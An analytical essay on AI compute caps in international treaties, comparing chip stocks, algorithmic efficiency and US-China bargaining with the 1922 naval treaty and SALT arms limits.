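- If power is scarce, every old chip uses electricity that could run a much better one, and the owner has a reason to throw it out early.

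Chips were scarce in 2026. Zuckerberg said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis made a similar claim about a three-year period in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, yet Google kept renting out P100s until September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years.

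AI chips can still be worth something after three or four years, but the models on sale change quickly. According to Epoch AI, the H100 and its close relative the H200 accounted for 71% of spending on AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1% in the last quarter of 2025. A treaty that listed chips by model, as the naval treaty listed ships by name, would have missed nearly all new purchases within five quarters.

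### A cap on the number of chips

Suppose that a treaty fixes the number of chips each country may own and lets owners replace old chips with new ones. If performance per chip grows 1.4 times a year, then after five years the same number of chips can do

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4

times as much work. This assumes that the chips are, on average, as old at the end as they were at the start. If every chip were new when the treaty began and owners replaced a fifth of them each year, the increase would be about 3.1 times, because some of the replacements would themselves be a few years old by then.

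The rate of 1.4 is one of several estimates. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman) gives 36% a year for chips in general over a long period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that performance per chip in the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2025. *The 2030 Compute Landscape* (Heffernan) cites a 2026 study by Del Sozzo and colleagues, which found that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 1.62 times a year. These estimates use 16-bit arithmetic.

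| Growth per chip, per year | Total compute after five years, same age mix | Total compute after five years, all chips new at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 (Rahman) | 4.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.4 (the example) | 5.4 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.6 (Pilz and colleagues) | 10.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 1.62 (Del Sozzo, cited by Heffernan) | 11.3 times | 5.4 times |

The higher rates are more relevant to a treaty on advanced AI because they describe the chips the largest developers buy. At those rates, a cap on the number of chips would let total compute grow roughly five- to elevenfold in five years.

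A cap that allowed unrestricted hardware replacement would be weak, but it would still hold back a good deal of growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's AI compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. Five years at that rate would multiply the stock by about 119, though the rate is unlikely to last that long.

The negotiators of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty avoided this problem by limiting tonnage and guns as well as ships. The closest match for chips would be a ceiling in H100-equivalents, so that an owner who bought faster chips would have to give up more old ones. But that unit reflects only peak speed, and chips are also improving in other ways.

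Epoch AI also estimated how many requests from AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, the world's chips could serve at once. That capacity grew 4.6 times in the same year, so each H100-equivalent could support about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Such work also depends on memory and on the links between chips, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. In Epoch AI's model, one GB300 serves eight times as many agent requests as one H200. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 reached only about half of its calculated output, so the real gain may be smaller. A country could run far more AI agents without exceeding a ceiling set in H100-equivalents.

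A treaty could also limit the performance of each new chip, much as the naval treaty limited the size of each new battleship. Chip companies can build to such a limit. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, and Epoch AI's figures imply that it does about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. Buyers still spent more than $4 billion on H20s in the first quarter of 2025. If a treaty limited only the performance of each chip, buyers would order more chips. Limiting the number of chips as well would cap their total performance, at least for 8-bit arithmetic. Companies would then have to keep making slow chips while knowing how to make fast ones, and a state that broke the treaty could go back to the fast designs at once.

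### A halt on new chips

If the treaty stops the production of AI chips altogether and owners retire their chips evenly over five years, a fifth of the original stock goes each year. After three years 40% remains, and after five years none remains.

If a treaty caps the number of chips, fast turnover makes total compute rise faster, because each retired chip can be replaced with a better one. If a treaty stops chip production, fast turnover shrinks total compute, because retired chips aren't replaced. A country that wanted to rebuild its stock would need a chip factory, which is much easier to find than a room full of chips.

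The 40% figure rests on two assumptions that make the halt look more effective. The first is that the stock is evenly spread in age, but most of the world's AI chips are very new. The second is that owners retire chips at five years, but the evidence above suggests that they could keep them longer. The table shows what happens when either assumption changes. The results for a young stock are based on sales growing 2.5-fold a year before the halt, as they have since 2024.

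| Assumption | Left after three years | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Even ages, five-year life | 40% | 0% |
| Even ages, eight-year life | 63% | 38% |
| Young stock, five-year life | 85% | 0% |
| Young stock, eight-year life | 99% | 94% |
| No retirement, 0.82% of chips fail each year | 98% | 96% |

The slower cases are probably more realistic, because a halt would make every existing chip more valuable and owners would look after chips they could not replace. For the first few years, a halt would therefore work much like a freeze. If the parties wanted the stock to shrink on schedule, the treaty would need retirement dates. The naval negotiators set these by listing which ships to scrap and in which years.

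A milder treaty might limit production instead of stopping it. If sales stay constant, the stock eventually settles at

stock = annual production × working life.

The world's stock of AI compute grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, so, ignoring retirements, that year's sales made up about 62% of the mid-2026 stock. If annual sales stayed constant and each chip lasted five years, the stock would settle at about 3.1 times its mid-2026 size. If each chip lasted eight years, it would settle at about 4.9 times. To hold the stock at its mid-2026 size, the parties would have to cut annual sales by about two thirds if chips lasted five years and by about 80% if they lasted eight. The production limit a treaty would need therefore depends on how long chips last, which is the subject of a dispute over depreciation that began as an argument about profits.

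Controlling production can also help without cutting sales. At recent growth rates, chips made after the treaty began would provide about 85% of the world's compute within two years, so identifiers or monitoring features added at the factory would soon cover most of the stock. Halting production would not have this benefit, because no new chips would replace the unmarked ones.

### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

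The same growth makes a baseline declaration go out of date sooner. Most ships on the 1922 naval lists would still belong there a decade later. But if every country had accurately declared its AI chips in mid-2025, chips not on that first list would have made up 62% of the compute on an accurate list a year later.

The declaration also takes time to compile. If it took three months, the stock would grow by about 27% in the meantime, far more than the estimated 3% of the world's compute that smugglers have taken to China.

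The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required a notice for each new ship. A similar rule for AI chips would need to be automated, because Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8,700 a day. Manufacturers could send serial numbers straight to a registry. The parties would also have to agree on when a chip starts to count, since Epoch AI notes that delivered chips may take additional time to be installed.

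Buildings last longer than the chips inside them. In October 2026 Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. A list of sites and their power connections would therefore stay accurate through several generations of chips, but inspectors could not tell from it how much compute a site holds. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, an owner who replaces all the chips every five years would get about 5.4 times as much compute from the same power supply with each replacement.

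### Growth during the negotiations

There is a good argument that growth before a treaty takes effect matters more than what happens afterward. At 2.6 times a year, the stock would become 6.8 times as large during two years of negotiation, rising from 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 135 million by the end of 2027. On the longer trend of 3.3 times a year that Epoch AI measured from 2022, it would become about 11 times as large. For agent work at the latest rate, the two-year figure is about 21 times.

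A slowdown would help, but probably not enough. Sales of new compute are already growing more slowly than in 2023, when they rose about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, the stock would still more than double during the talks. Some buyers would surely order early if they expected a ceiling.

Retirements would take a long time to undo the growth in the chip stock during negotiations. Suppose the parties negotiate for two years at the current growth rate and then halt production completely. If chips retire evenly over five years, the stock would take about 4.3 years to fall back to its size on the day the talks began. It would take nearly five years if the stock were as young as today's, and about seven if owners kept their chips for eight years.

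I find the reply convincing as a point about priorities, because a crude agreement reached in three months would cap a stock about 1.3 times its starting size, while a more careful one reached after two years would cap a stock nearly seven times its starting size. The naval conference did move that fast. Its delegates debated for three months, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The holiday also ran from the day the conference opened, although the treaty did not take effect until August 1923. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of unfinished ships as well as finished ones.

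A compute treaty could set its ceiling in the same way, at the stock on the day talks open, so that nobody gained by rushing to buy chips. But if the talks then lasted two years at current growth, about 85% of the world's AI compute would be above the ceiling at signing. Spending on AI chips was about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and two years at that rate comes to nearly $500 billion. Few governments would want to order companies to switch off that much equipment. A halt on sales during the talks would avoid the problem, but the parties would first have to agree on the halt and on a way to check it.

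## How closely does compute track dangerous capability?

Governments would cap compute only because of what developers can build with it, so a cap depends on a link between the compute that goes into a model and the danger the model poses. Lawmakers considered that link strong enough to write into law in 2023 and 2024, but it has since weakened.

### Why compute became the proxy

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed every model on a single scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 2.65. Among models built with the same methods, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

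C = k × ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, b reflects the quality of the methods and data, and k is how much extra compute raises capability. Ho and colleagues estimate k at about 0.17, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year from more compute and better methods combined.

For years the largest training runs produced the most capable models. OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of GPT, up to GPT-4, than for the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow worked out a trend from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. He or she found that GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well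 as the trend predicted.

Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which criticizes the whole approach, argues that it appeals to policymakers because compute is measurable.

A more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a "very imperfect" one. A small model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen, while a much larger one might only write better advertisements. The American executive order of 2023 allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

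*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a worldwide moratorium on large training runs outside one international body, concedes that the plan works only while compute "remains a strong proxy" for how advanced a model is.

### How fast does the need for compute fall?

Better methods and data let developers reach the same benchmark score with less compute each year. The main estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves differ by a factor of twenty.

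The most widely cited estimate of how fast algorithms improve, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from better methods at about six times a year. They measured k in three families of Meta's Llama models, applied the average to other models, and attributed the remaining rise in capability to better methods. The three families gave estimates of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

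The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, found much faster progress between 2023 and 2025. For its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the analyst took each level on an index of ten benchmarks and drew a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a level falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The analyst's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

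These analyses measure different things. The figure of three leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model with examples and feedback, and that stage has improved quickly since 2024. MIRI's figure includes the gains from post-training, as well as models that learned from the output of stronger ones, which Ho and colleagues left out of their main estimate. Most importantly, MIRI measured how quickly others catch up with a score that somebody has already reached. That is easier than reaching it first, because followers know the goal is possible and can often learn from the leader's model.

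The evidence is also thin. One of MIRI's trend lines implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year. Training aimed at the benchmarks may also explain part of newer models' scores. After reviewing the estimates, Epoch AI settled on a fall of about 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50.

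The catch-up rate matters most for a treaty meant to keep everyone below a known level of danger. An effective cap would probably lower that rate, because followers would have no new, stronger models to copy. But Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, including those too large to train under their ban, so followers could still learn from them for some years.

### Compute outside the main training run

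Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers learned to get much more from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget.

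GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. If OpenAI had followed its old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year of progress at the frontier. An inspector who ranked the two models by FLOP would probably have judged GPT-4.5 the more capable.

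In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Some very large models, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their rivals.

New models may again use more training compute than earlier ones. In September 2025, developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months, according to Epoch AI. Once post-training makes up a large share of the total, further growth in it raises the total just as growth in pre-training did, so Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A cap that counted both pre-training and post-training could cover this growth.

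A cap on the final training run would not cover the compute used for experiments. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even as the training run for its flagship model got smaller.

Inference is harder to include. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model used more compute for each answer, though this is an illustration, not a measurement. The extra compute raises the cost of every answer, which is expensive for a company with millions of customers but perhaps cheap for someone who needs one dangerous answer. MIRI cites research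 in which AI models produced working cyberattacks at about $24 each.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) offers a partial reply. If dangerous results need a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be monitoring those clusters.

Another way to save training compute is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. The usual count covers only the small model. If a regulator also counted the compute spent on the stronger model, most of the saving would disappear, but the developer may not know that figure, especially if it copied a competitor's model without permission, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing.

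Developers also publish the weights of some models, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that capabilities first seen at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A cap on training cannot stop people from running a model once its weights are public. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary external drive.

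### What happens to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because models of that size, built with today's methods, are just short of dangerous. If efficiency improves r times a year, the cap that allows the same performance after t years is

10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ.

At three times a year, the cap after three years must be 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At six times a year, it must be 10²⁶ ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³. The table adds the faster estimates, the number of H100s that could complete a run at the cap in a year, and the time until sixteen H100s would be enough. Sixteen is the largest group of chips that Scher and colleagues would leave outside monitored facilities. As before, each chip runs at a third of its peak 16-bit speed.

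| Efficiency gain per year | Cap after three years | H100s needed for a one-year run at that cap | Time until sixteen H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 350 | 5.8 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 44 | 3.6 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ FLOP | 10 | 2.8 years |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 3 | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1, for 16 days | 1.6 years |

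Faster chips would shorten these times further. The last two rows use the catch-up rate, which would probably slow down under a cap, so they are close to a worst case.

The stricter proposals start with thresholds closer to the limit of what inspectors can monitor. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, falling sixfold each year, would have to reach about 4.6 × 10²¹ after three years. A run of that size would take sixteen H100s about ten days, and it is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would require a developer to seek approval.

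If the parties instead left the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, models would keep improving, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 capability units a year, compared with the recent 0.55. At that rate, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take nearly two years instead of one. Their estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a fixed cap might slow progress by anywhere from a tenth to four fifths.

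### Would a cap slow its own erosion?

These calculations assume that a cap would not slow improvements in efficiency. It might, because finding and testing better methods also takes compute. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers.

The strongest evidence that a cap would slow the erosion comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, and they judged from other research that the untested ones would contribute less than another tenfold, which left at least 99% of the gain unexplained.

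Gundlach and colleagues found much of the efficiency gain by comparing models at different scales. In 2017 developers began to replace an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Epoch AI interprets the results as showing that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Balancing model size and training data better also helps more at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute, these two changes accounted for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale). If that is right, developers got much of their efficiency by making their runs bigger, and a cap would stop them from gaining more this way.

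That conclusion depends on a long extrapolation. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI describes extending their results to 10²³ as "heroically extrapolating". The earlier study behind the threefold estimate looked for an effect of scale and judged it negligible. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year before its article without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

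The main evidence on the other side comes from 36 improvements that went into two openly documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each one. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips of a 2016 design. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no FLOP because they only made the same calculations run faster. Researchers could still have developed about half of the improvements if regulators had capped compute at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or capped hardware at eight H100s.

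Barnett's figures come from the papers that introduced each improvement, so they leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. They also cover only pre-training. The median compute used to develop an improvement has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and Barnett projects that it will reach about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A cap at that level would then affect a good deal of research. But researchers with less compute might turn to ideas that need less, and those would help small runs most.

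How much a cap constrains research depends on what it limits. A ban on single runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would still let a laboratory run a thousand experiments of 10²³ FLOP each. It would mainly prevent researchers from checking whether an idea still works at large scale. A ceiling on a country's total stock of chips would constrain research more, because laboratories would have to divide the same hardware between experiments and paying customers.

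Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for missing compute, using data on wages, staff and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, people and compute are good substitutes, so a laboratory short of chips could hire more researchers. In the other, research depends on experiments nearly as large as the leading models, and extra researchers help very little without them. The results are based on 27 observations, which are not enough to establish which version is right.

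AI systems that do research themselves would make a compute cap less effective. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of an agreement to restrain AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. It also assumes that research on the same compute becomes ten times as fast between the point when AI can first automate coding and the point when it surpasses top human scientists. Under these assumptions, a treaty would have to cut research compute a hundredfold to cancel the tenfold speed-up. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that if better algorithms help only on larger runs, progress on fixed compute eventually stalls, even with AI doing the research. But the paper adds that researchers restricted to small runs might learn to make better use of them, as academic laboratories already do.

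A cap would probably slow the research that weakens it, but not much in the first few years, because laboratories would still have ideas they had not fully used and strong models to learn from. That is one reason Barnett argues that a restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on research as well as on hardware. Governments could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, since fairly few people can advance the frontier. But a state would find it hard to prove that it had no secret research programme, and interviews would be far less useful if AI could do the research.

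### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use training compute, but only to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so the threshold misses fewer models made by distillation.

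California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered distilled copies of frontier models if the compute for the copy cost more than $5 million. Neither law counts inference.

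The AI researcher Sara Hooker has made the best-known case against such thresholds. In a passage that Ansari quotes, she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted. *The LLM Mirage* objects that thresholds define the frontier by what goes into a model instead of what it does in use. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) adds that some improvements need no extra compute, so a model can become more capable without crossing a threshold.

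Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports them as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Such a filter can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. If it picks out a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, and if it misses a dangerous one, regulators may still find it by other means.

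This defence doesn't apply to a treaty cap, which has no second stage to correct such mistakes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* praises how the American order and the European law use compute, but it also warns against letting compute thresholds directly decide high-stakes questions, as an international ban on training runs would do.

The best argument for a cap is that testing a finished model comes too late. Barnett points out that weights are easy to copy and that a government might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. A treaty meant to prevent such models from being built has to rely on something known before training starts. Of the measures proposed so far that can be known by then, compute is the best.

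### Launchers and warheads

The units in arms treaties were proxies too, and some became much less accurate over time. SALT I counted launchers just as the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target. From 1970 it put three-warhead Minuteman III missiles into 550 of its 1,054 silos, and Poseidon missiles, which typically carried ten warheads, into 496 of its submarine launch tubes. The programme raised the number of separate targets that the 1,710 American launchers on land and at sea could attack from about 1,710 to about 7,300.

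American striking power measured this way rose a little over fourfold in about eight years, or roughly 20% a year, while the number of launchers stayed the same. The new warheads were smaller, so their total explosive power rose much less. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed cap would rise as much as striking power did in only 16 months. At tenfold a year, it would take less than eight months. Over the five-year term of SALT I, even the slowest estimate, threefold a year, would produce a 243-fold increase.

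The superpowers had time to change what they counted. SALT II, signed in 1979, set a separate limit of 1,200 on launchers for ballistic missiles with multiple warheads. The negotiators counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them. A state had to flight-test a new warhead arrangement before relying on it, and the other side could track the flights with radars and listening posts.

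Better training methods give no such signal. A laboratory can develop one in private, and once someone publishes it, it improves the results of every chip in the world, including old ones. As a measure of capability, compute drifts faster than launchers did, and the drift also benefits more parties. The extra warheads went to the two countries that had signed the treaty, and each could respond to the other's. Cheaper training also helps states outside the treaty, companies and eventually small groups. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

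Physics also limited how inaccurate launcher counts could become as a measure, because a missile can lift only so much weight and therefore carry only so many warheads. But nobody knows the smallest amount of compute that could produce a dangerous model.

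## Do states have the same reasons to accept a ceiling on compute?

Even if inspectors could verify a compute cap perfectly, governments would still need a reason to accept one. In 1922 a ceiling on warships saved the naval powers money. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were close enough to equal that neither expected to gain much from building more missiles. A compute cap differs from those limits both in what it would save governments and in what they could expect to gain by building more.

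### Battleships cost money and AI chips earn it

In the year to June 1921 the US Navy spent about $650 million, roughly an eighth of all federal spending and a little under 1% of national output. Two years later it spent about $333 million. Much of that fall came from demobilisation after the First World War, but without a treaty the navy's building programme would have pushed spending up again. When Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened the Washington conference, he offered to scrap fifteen capital ships still under construction, on which the country had already spent more than $330 million. Japan had even more to gain, since its navy took nearly a third of the national budget.

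Battleships brought in no income, and their military value depended on how many the other navies had. If every navy stopped building them at once, each country would stay about as secure and save the money.

AI hardware does bring in income. Tom's Hardware put the planned 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $725 billion. That is a little over 2% of American output, though the companies spend some of it abroad and some on things other than AI. In August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion.

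Together those revenues are only about a seventh of the four companies' spending, but this doesn't show that a cap would save money, as the 1922 limits did. The comparison leaves out what Google and Meta earn from better advertising, what cloud companies earn from other customers, and the later revenue that investors expect. Any savings would also go to companies, whereas in 1922 they went to the governments that signed. The United States could have outbuilt every other navy in the 1920s, but Congress didn't want to pay for it. In 2026 private investors are paying, and the treasury collects tax on the result.

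Part of the spending on compute resembles a naval race, in that a company may build a bigger cluster only because a competitor has one. A cap on both companies would save that money without changing their relative positions. It is hard to say how much of the spending is of this kind.

The cost also depends on the type of cap. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on new training runs, which would leave existing models in use. Companies could keep much of their current income but would lose what customers would have paid for better models. A ceiling on the total stock of chips would also limit sales of existing services. Most of that cost would fall on the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is.

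President Trump raised the economic objection after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, when he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" AI rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Such losses can come quickly. In January 2025 Nvidia lost roughly $589 billion of its market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*). A treaty that halted chip sales would probably do more damage.

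### How far apart the two sides are

By 1972 each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other, so more missiles made little difference. They signed SALT I on the same day as a treaty limiting missile defences, which kept both sides vulnerable. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union about 1.5 times as many missile launchers as the United States, but the Americans had more bombers and more warheads per missile, so both governments could call the result parity.

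Arms talks failed when the gap between the two sides was wide. The Soviets rejected a missile freeze in 1964 over inspections, but the freeze would also have locked in an American lead of several to one, so they had little reason to accept the limits themselves.

The compute gap in 2026 is closer to the situation in 1964. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. It models two American policies. Under the first, Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud companies. Under the second, Washington strictly enforces its controls on chips and rentals and blocks sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

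| American policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows strongly | 2030, if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed rentals | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely. The 2030 range of 3 to 17 matters for a treaty because each government can believe whichever end suits it.

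A sevenfold lead in compute is equivalent to a lead of one or two years. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold a year, a follower with equally good methods would catch up in about ten months. If they cut it threefold a year, catching up would take about 21 months. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

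AI has no clear counterpart to mutual vulnerability. China would still have its nuclear weapons if it fell behind in AI, which limits what an American lead could achieve. That limit would change if AI helped the leading country find submarines or disable missile launch systems, and nobody knows how likely that is.

### Would a lead last?

The more a government thinks a lead in AI is worth, the more it would give up by accepting a ceiling on compute. Disagreement about the value of a lead centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If they could eventually do this without people, the first country to reach that point might gain a permanent lead. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many officials and analysts who favour strict controls see a short window in which the United States can use its compute advantage. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until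 November 2026, and others regard self-improvement as another step in ordinary development.

Optimism about winning the AI race can keep two states from agreeing on a ceiling. Suppose, using invented scores, that winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth 0, and that a treaty can divide 100 points between the two sides however they agree. The leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, and the follower thinks it has a 40% chance. They can't both be right, but rivals who work in secret are often both optimistic. The leader will not sign for less than 80 points, and the follower will not sign for less than 40. Those minimums add up to 120, so no division satisfies both.

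Now add a chance, d, that the race ends in disaster for everyone, for example because people lose control of an AI system, and give each side −100 in that case. The least that each side will accept becomes

- leader: 80(1 − d) − 100d = 80 − 180d
- follower: 40(1 − d) − 100d = 40 − 140d

The sum is 120 − 320d, which falls to 100 when d is 6.25%. Above that, a treaty can make both sides better off.

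If a lead fades, winning might be worth 60 points and losing 40. The same steps then give a threshold of only 1.3%. The last row of the table assumes that a cap takes 5 points from each side through lost income and exposure to inspectors.

| | A lead is decisive | A lead fades |
|---|---|---|
| Points the two sides demand if there is no danger | 120 | 104 |
| Chance of disaster at which a treaty becomes possible | 6.3% | 1.3% |
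| The same, if the cap costs each side 5 points | 9.4% | 4.6% |

So a decisive lead makes a treaty harder to reach, but not impossible if both governments are frightened enough. The calculation makes a treaty look easier to reach than it is, because it assumes that a cap removes the danger completely, that both sides agree on its size, and that nobody cheats. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly often fear it most and also put the most value on a lead, while people who expect gradual change often see little danger and therefore little need for a cap.

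### Can China accept second place?

If the treaty froze compute at the present ratio of about seven to one, and points were divided in proportion to compute, China would get 12.5 points. On the scores above for a decisive lead, it would accept only if it put the chance of disaster at about 20% or more. With an equal ceiling, the United States would accept only if it put that chance at about 17% or more. At five to three, the ratio between the American and Japanese battleship limits in 1922, both would accept if they put the chance at about 10% or more.

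In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

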